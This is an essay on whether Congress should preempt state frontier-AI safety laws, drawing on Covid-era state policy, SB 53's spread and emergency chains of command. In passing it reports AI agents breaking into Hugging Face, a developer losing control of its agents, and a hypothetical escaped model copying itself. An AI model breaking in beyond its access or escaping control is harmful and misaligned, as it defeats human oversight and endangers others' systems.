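The most common argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, its most active advocate, writes that a patchwork would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert money that developers could spend on safety, especially at start-ups. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported more than 781 AI bills then pending in state legislatures. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reports. Representative Obernolte said his FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

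Lehane gives no figure for the cost, and his point about start-ups applies poorly to the laws on catastrophic risk. The heaviest duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The three laws are also so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. The patchwork is in the hundreds of bills about chatbots, hiring and deepfakes. Yet the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left most of those bills alone and overridden state rules on catastrophic risk, the one area where states already agree.

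The state laws also leave room for a federal rule. All three states can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and Illinois could also accept one for safety frameworks and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that federal audits would have to be at least as rigorous as Illinois's own.

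Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a better criticism of the paperwork. Large developers must file SB 53's quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and may come to treat them as a formality. That is a reason to fix the requirement, but a federal law with the same requirement would have the same problem.

A second argument is democratic. If companies build one model for the whole country, the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented SB 53 at its signing as a blueprint that would shape AI policy "beyond our borders". In the two-state model, having the stricter state set everyone's rules is the worst result short of having no rules at all.

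California has more reason to hold back than state A, because the developers are its own companies and their employees pay its income tax. If state A bore the cost in both states, it would choose 3, which is too low for either state when *k* = 0.4. Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 looks more like that case than like overreach. The rules that California has in effect exported so far are disclosure requirements, which cost Texans almost nothing and which Congress can override at any time. The objection is much stronger against an order that turns off a model in Texas.

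State legislators accept the case for uniformity when they impose it themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California and Illinois both bar their own cities from regulating frontier AI. Chicago's city council could make most of the same arguments against the state that the state makes against Congress. Illinois legislators could fairly answer that they replaced local rules with substantive state rules, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them.

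The best of these arguments for preemption is that the federal government has more expertise. Lehane writes that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. He is right about testing, because no state could run the classified benchmark that national security agencies use to measure a model's hacking skill, and fifty attempts to copy it would be a waste.

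The law firm Akerman notes that Illinois's law relies on private auditors for AI expertise the state may lack. But very few such auditors exist yet. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, people have roughly a year and a half to build the skills before audits begin in 2028. Federal expertise is also limited because CAISI is small.

Even if federal testers were excellent, that would justify putting them in charge of testing and little else. An official at Cal OES does not need to understand a model's weights to phone six water companies and tell them which accounts are being used to attack them. Classified testing also does not require Congress to stop the developer from telling Cal OES about the attacks.

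### Brandeis's laboratory

The phrase that defenders of state laws quote most comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to manufacture and sell ice and let the state refuse one if existing companies already met demand. Brandeis wrote that a state may serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". The view that states should be free to try different policies so that others can learn from the results is now called laboratory federalism.

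Brandeis was asking judges, not Congress, to leave state legislatures alone. His last condition, that the experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country, also amounts to a low *k*. A poor reporting deadline in Illinois would harm few people outside the state, but a state that hosts a developer would put people everywhere at risk by experimenting with lax containment.

For state experiments to help, somebody also has to use the results. Covid is the best recent test of whether that happens, because states adopted very different policies and researchers recorded them. For example, the database that Skinner, Flannery and colleagues (2022) describe in *A database of US state policies to mitigate COVID-19* records the dates and components of each state's measures.

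Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough comparison of the states in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, published in The Lancet. They estimated each state's Covid deaths from January 2020 to July 2022, corrected for underreporting, and adjusted the rates for age and common illnesses such as diabetes. Hawaii had the lowest adjusted rate, at 147 deaths per 100,000 people, and Arizona the highest, at 581. They estimate that about 504,000 fewer Americans would have died if every state had matched New Hampshire's unadjusted rate.

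Policy explained only part of that gap. States that used more mandates and kept them longer had fewer infections but not significantly fewer deaths. States with higher vaccination rates had fewer deaths. The governor's party made no measurable difference, although states with more Trump voters in 2020 did worse. Poverty, education, access to good health care and people's trust in one another also mattered, none of which a governor can change in a month. Mandates had no clear association with state output, but states that closed restaurants for longer lost more jobs.

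These are associations in 51 places, and most states imposed their mandates at about the same time, so the effects of different mandates are hard to separate. Oklahoma would have had an estimated 32% fewer infections with California's policies, but the uncertainty range is 2% to 63%. *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* discusses a study that sought a cleaner comparison, between counties in Illinois, which had a stay-at-home order, and counties across the border in Iowa, which did not. That design removes many regional differences, but the researchers had only one period of data from before the order.

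Other evaluations were too narrow. *Incomplete assessments* (Bavli, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two prominent sets of studies of the pandemic response and concluded that they had largely avoided weighing the benefits of policies against their harms. A state experiment that measures only infections can't show whether a closure was worth it.

The states did produce more knowledge than a uniform national policy would have. But the Lancet study appeared in April 2023, about three weeks before the federal health emergency ended, which was too late to help the governors who ran the experiment.

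### Whether governors learned from one another

*Following the Science* (Murray and Murray, 2022) studied when governors issued stay-at-home orders during a 41-day period in the first wave. Scientific, political and economic factors all influenced their timing, but when other governors acted mattered most.

That was probably imitation rather than learning. *The value conflict between freedom and security*, a study of Covid policies in democracies and autocracies, lists four ways a policy can spread: governments learn from its results, compete, respond to pressure from above, or simply imitate. Most stay-at-home orders came within about three weeks of California's. An infected person could take a week or two to reach a hospital, so governors who signed in late March had almost no results to learn from. Imitating may still have been sensible, because a governor who is unsure what to do and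 sees twenty others close their states has some evidence that closing is reasonable.

Governors moved further apart after results became available. Bollyky and colleagues found that by late March 2020 at least 90% of states had some closure, gathering limit or stay-at-home order. From that April, policy increasingly split along party lines. When infections and deaths surged in the winter of 2020–21, more Democratic-leaning states than Republican-leaning ones brought mandates back. Mask policy also differed by party. *Evaluating the Impact of Mask Mandates and Political Party Affiliation* counts 39 states with a statewide mask mandate and finds that the mandates lasted 206 days on average in Republican states and 430 in Democratic ones. Research cited in *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* identified the governor's party as the most important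 predictor of whether a state required masks.

If governors had mainly been following the evidence, those who faced similar outbreaks should have moved toward similar policies. Some of the difference in their policies may exist because voters in different states wanted different trade-offs between health and jobs. But there is little evidence that states correct one another during an emergency, and more evidence that their differences help people plan for the next one.

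### How SB 53 spread

AI legislation is a second test, in calmer conditions. SB 1047 would have put duties on both developers and the companies that supply computing power. After Newsom vetoed it, state bills moved from liability toward transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 followed in September 2025. New York and Illinois then passed laws with nearly the same definitions, thresholds and duties.

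*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats states as laboratories for AI policy. It finds that bills lost their most controversial provisions as states learned from one another, and that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect" once it became the benchmark. New York legislators dropped a provision from their bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. In July 2025, California legislators added to SB 53 a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote.

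New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before California's SB 53 had taken effect, and legislators then amended it to match SB 53. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's act on July 6, 2026. Cal OES's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Neither legislature could have known whether California's reports were useful, because hardly any evidence existed. They had learned what could pass, which is worth knowing, but Brandeis had in mind learning from a policy's results.

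Companies also helped the model spread. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* cites a Politico report that OpenAI was lobbying for similar laws in California, New York and then Illinois. CSIS adds that the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups advised on most of the state bills and on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Such outside influence is normal in state politics. *Autism spectrum disorder, politics, and the generosity of insurance mandates* cites earlier research that found states combine what they see elsewhere with information from professional bodies, advocates and interest groups. But the shared influence makes three similar laws weaker evidence than they would be if three legislatures had reached the same answer separately.

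Copying also spreads mistakes. Fifteen days after Pritzker signed, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an event that California did not count as reportable. New York and Illinois had adopted the same definition. If one of the three had written its own, officials might now have a law that covered the attack to compare with two that did not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that states can continue as "laboratories of democracy by developing harmonized frontier safety laws", but states learn little from one another when their laws are the same.

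The three states' laws differ in a few ways. Only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees' safety concerns and to send monthly updates to those who use it, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The reporting deadlines also differ.

Even these differences will be hard to learn from, because all three laws cover the same handful of companies. The developers that Illinois audits also report to California, so no group of large developers will go unaudited for comparison. Officials could compare each company before and after the audits began, but its models will have changed completely in the meantime. State experiments work much better where each state regulates different companies. If Ohio required water companies to practice running their systems by hand and Indiana did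 not, the next attack would show whether the practice helped, and the experiment would put few people outside Indiana at risk.

States can give Congress a tested draft. CSIS notes that the June 2026 House draft based its safety provisions on the same core elements as the state laws and borrowed a scheme for independent verification from Virginia and Connecticut. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and others write that California's experience putting SB 53 into practice could also supply evidence for federal policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, supports the same basic approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. With a year of incident reports, Congress will be able to judge that approach better than it could have in the summer of 2026.

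### When Washington does nothing

Supporters of state laws can point to Congress's inaction, an argument that doesn't depend on the value of state experiments. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that when Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. Illinois was one of several states that went ahead with regulation six months after Trump warned them not to, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.

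Stopgap state laws could reduce the pressure for something better, since Congress has less reason to act if companies can live with three similar state laws and voters believe somebody is dealing with the problem. So far the state laws do not seem to have had that effect. The House draft of June 2026 came after California and New York had legislated, and OpenAI, which helped spread the state template, is asking for a federal version. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, predicts that either a patchwork of state laws or a de facto standard would eventually push the federal government to pass a stronger, uniform law.

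Trahan's office told Roll Call that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers belong at the federal level and would work better there. That may be true, but only once the federal system exists. In the two-state model, blocking state rules without replacing them causes more than five times as much loss as any separate state rules do. A national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said. A statute could also meet that condition on timing by keeping state reporting duties in force until the new federal office can receive reports.

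States are also useful as a backup after a federal law passes. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government, which reformers usually call waste, protects against failure as a spare part does. For example, if federal officials missed 30% of dangerous models and California's missed 50%, both would miss only 15%, provided their mistakes were unrelated. States served as a backup at least once during the 2020 pandemic, when governors closed businesses without a federal closure order.

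The calculation does not hold if both governments depend on the same source. If the developer does not notice a problem, or decides not to report it, federal and state officials both miss it. A second government is most useful when it has its own way of finding out. The California attorney general's investigation of OpenAI is a better example of a backup because it used subpoenas, which is how the state learned how often the company had lost control of its agents.

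The last argument for the states is accountability. In *New York v. United States* (1992), a forerunner of *Printz*, the Supreme Court worried that voters would not know whom to blame if Congress could make state officials carry out its policies. Federal AI policy is currently hard to hold to account for a different reason. The government has not published its testing framework, and it never gave Anthropic a full explanation for the June directive. State legislators passed their laws in public, and people in California can vote on the results.

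Letting states regulate makes officials more accountable only where it is clear which government was responsible for what. During Covid, authority was split, so the president could say that supplies were the governors' job, and governors could say that the federal government had taken their masks. Both were partly right, and a voter in Michigan had no good way to divide the blame. A federal floor would make responsibility fairly clear for rules made in advance, since Congress would answer for the minimum and each state would answer for any stricter rules it adopted or for having none.

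### Who gives the orders

Once an emergency has begun, the argument for one chain of command is much stronger. Alexander Hamilton made the classic version in *The Federalist* No. 23 in 1787, arguing that nobody can foresee all the dangers a nation will face, so the government responsible for its defense needs powers to match. In the utility attack, this argument implies that six governors, each with incomplete information, should not separately decide what a San Francisco company does with a model used in all fifty states.

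Probability supports Hamilton here. Suppose that in a given crisis the 50 states and Washington each had a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless model. If each decided separately, the chance that at least one would stop it is 1 − 0.98⁵¹, or about 64%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most mistaken member of a group tends to decide when any member can act alone for everybody. The 64% figure is too high for real governors, because they would read the same news and most have no developer in their state. With five governments, the chance is about 10%. But if a developer can't separate its customers by state, one governor's error would cut off the whole country, including security teams using the model to defend themselves.

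Sending incident reports to more than one agency is therefore useful, since an agency that misjudges a report wastes only some hours. Giving more than one agency the power to shut down a model is riskier, because a mistaken order can disrupt hospitals in other states that use the model.

Hamilton's argument supports preemption, though, only if someone in the federal government can act. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress preempt state laws aimed at the same risks and require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. But it also says that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments", as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The plan would therefore keep fifty states from acting on these risks without putting anyone else in charge. The July FRONTIER Act was more consistent, because it limited the states but also gave the commerce secretary a power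 to stop models.

A single commander can also fail to act, or act for political reasons. The official might move slowly against a company allied with the administration, or quickly against one that criticizes it. CSIS makes a related point about Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public. No authority could have compelled that choice, and another company might have decided differently.

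Congress could divide emergency powers by how far each order reaches. A federal official would decide whether to stop a model for the whole country. Each governor would keep control of measures inside the state, such as telling hospitals to disconnect the model or ordering utilities to run by hand, since a mistake there mostly hurts the people who elected the governor. The state where the developer is based could stop the model itself, but only if it had asked the federal official to act and had received no written decision within, say, 24 hours. The state's order would lapse as soon as the federal official decided either way. A written refusal would at least leave a record of who had chosen to keep the model running.

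The time limit is the weak part of this arrangement. Twenty-four hours would be slow for an escaped model copying itself every few minutes, but a much shorter limit would not give a federal official time to check whether the state was right. Congress would also have to say explicitly that the reserve power covers customers in other states, or the developer would spend those hours preparing a dormant Commerce Clause suit. With rules made in advance, legislators can leave such details to the courts and correct them later, but an emergency order has to work the first time it is used.
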